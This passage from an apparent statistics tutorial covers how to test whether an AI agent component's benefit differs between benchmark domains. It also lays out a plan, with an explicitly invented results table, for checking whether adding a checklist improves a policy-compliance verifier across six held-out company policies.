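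### Testing whether an effect differs between domains

A component may help more under one policy than another, which statisticians call an interaction. To test for one, researchers have to repeat the ablation in every domain and compare the effects directly. A significant effect in one domain and a nonsignificant effect in another are not enough to show an interaction.

PolicyGuide's true gain over the unguided agent might well be the same in airline and retail, even though only the airline gain has a 95% interval that excludes zero. The interval is 2 to 30 points in airline and −7 to 10.5 in retail. The two gains differ by 14.2 points. Their margins of error are about 14 and 8.75 points, which for independent results combine as √(14² + 8.75²), or about 16.5. The interval for the difference therefore runs from about −2 to 31 points, which includes zero.

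PolicyGuide clearly helps more in telecom than in retail. Its gain is 40 points larger there, with an interval from about 27 to 54. The researchers' explanation, that telecom has many more steps whose order matters, is plausible. However, the three domains also differ in their tools, tasks and customers, and three domains are too few to establish which difference is responsible.

The difference between an ablation's effects in two domains is less certain than either effect on its own. When both domains have the same number of tasks and similar noise, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.4 times as large as for each effect. An ablation that is barely large enough to detect an effect in each domain will usually miss a moderate difference between them.

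### A plan for six policies

Suppose a company has six policies, covering hotel bookings, banking, insurance, staff records, expenses and clinic appointments. Its developers want to know whether adding a checklist to a verifier will help with policies they haven't written yet.

1. They develop the verifier on τ²-bench's public policies and leave their own six alone. If they used even one of the six for tuning, five would remain, and a sign test could no longer reach the 5% level.
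2. Before testing, they write down one main comparison, the share of correct verdicts with and without the checklist. They also freeze the prompt, the threshold and the procedure for generating a checklist.
3. People who did not work on the verifier write 60 cases for each policy. They choose ten clauses per policy and write three violations and three permitted actions for each, so that every domain has the same share of violations.
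4. Two people label each case separately, following a written rule. They settle disagreements before seeing any verdicts, and keep a record of the doubtful cases.
5. The developers run every case once with each version. They repeat the cases for one policy five times to find out how often the verdict changes by itself.
6. They also remove the conversation under all six policies, and calculate the scores for constant answers of "violation" and "no violation", which need no model calls. They correct these secondary comparisons by Holm's method.

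The table shows invented results for the main comparison.

| Policy | Correct without checklist | Correct with checklist | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel bookings | 43 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 11.7 |
| Banking | 40 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 15.0 |
| Insurance | 45 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 10.0 |
| Staff records | 44 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Expenses | 41 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 11.7 |
| Clinic appointments | 46 of 60 | 49 of 60 | 5.0 |

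The checklist helped under all six policies, so the sign test gives a p-value of 0.031. The average gain is 9.4 points, with a t interval from 4.8 to 14.1 points. The range from 3.3 to 15.0 points is a 97% interval for the median gain across policies of this kind, and it doesn't assume that gains are normally distributed.

The result is fragile. If the checklist had led to two fewer correct verdicts on staff records instead of two more, the sign test's p-value would have been 0.22. The t interval would still have excluded zero (1.4 to 15.2), but the conclusion would have depended on assuming a normal distribution.

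The developers should not conclude that the checklist is nearly useless for staff records. Suppose that in banking 12 cases were right only with the checklist and 3 only without it, and for staff records the counts were 7 and 5. The difference between the two gains is 11.7 points, with an interval from about −5 to 28, which includes zero. The developers could write more cases for staff records if the answer matters to them.

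The gain under the next policy may differ from the average gain. If the seventh policy resembles the first six, a t-based prediction puts its measured gain on 60 new cases between −3 and 22 points, and there is a one-in-seven chance, even if gains don't follow a bell curve, that it will be smaller than all six gains in the table. The company should therefore test the checklist again when it writes a seventh policy. If it leaves that policy out of development too, it can add the result to the other six.
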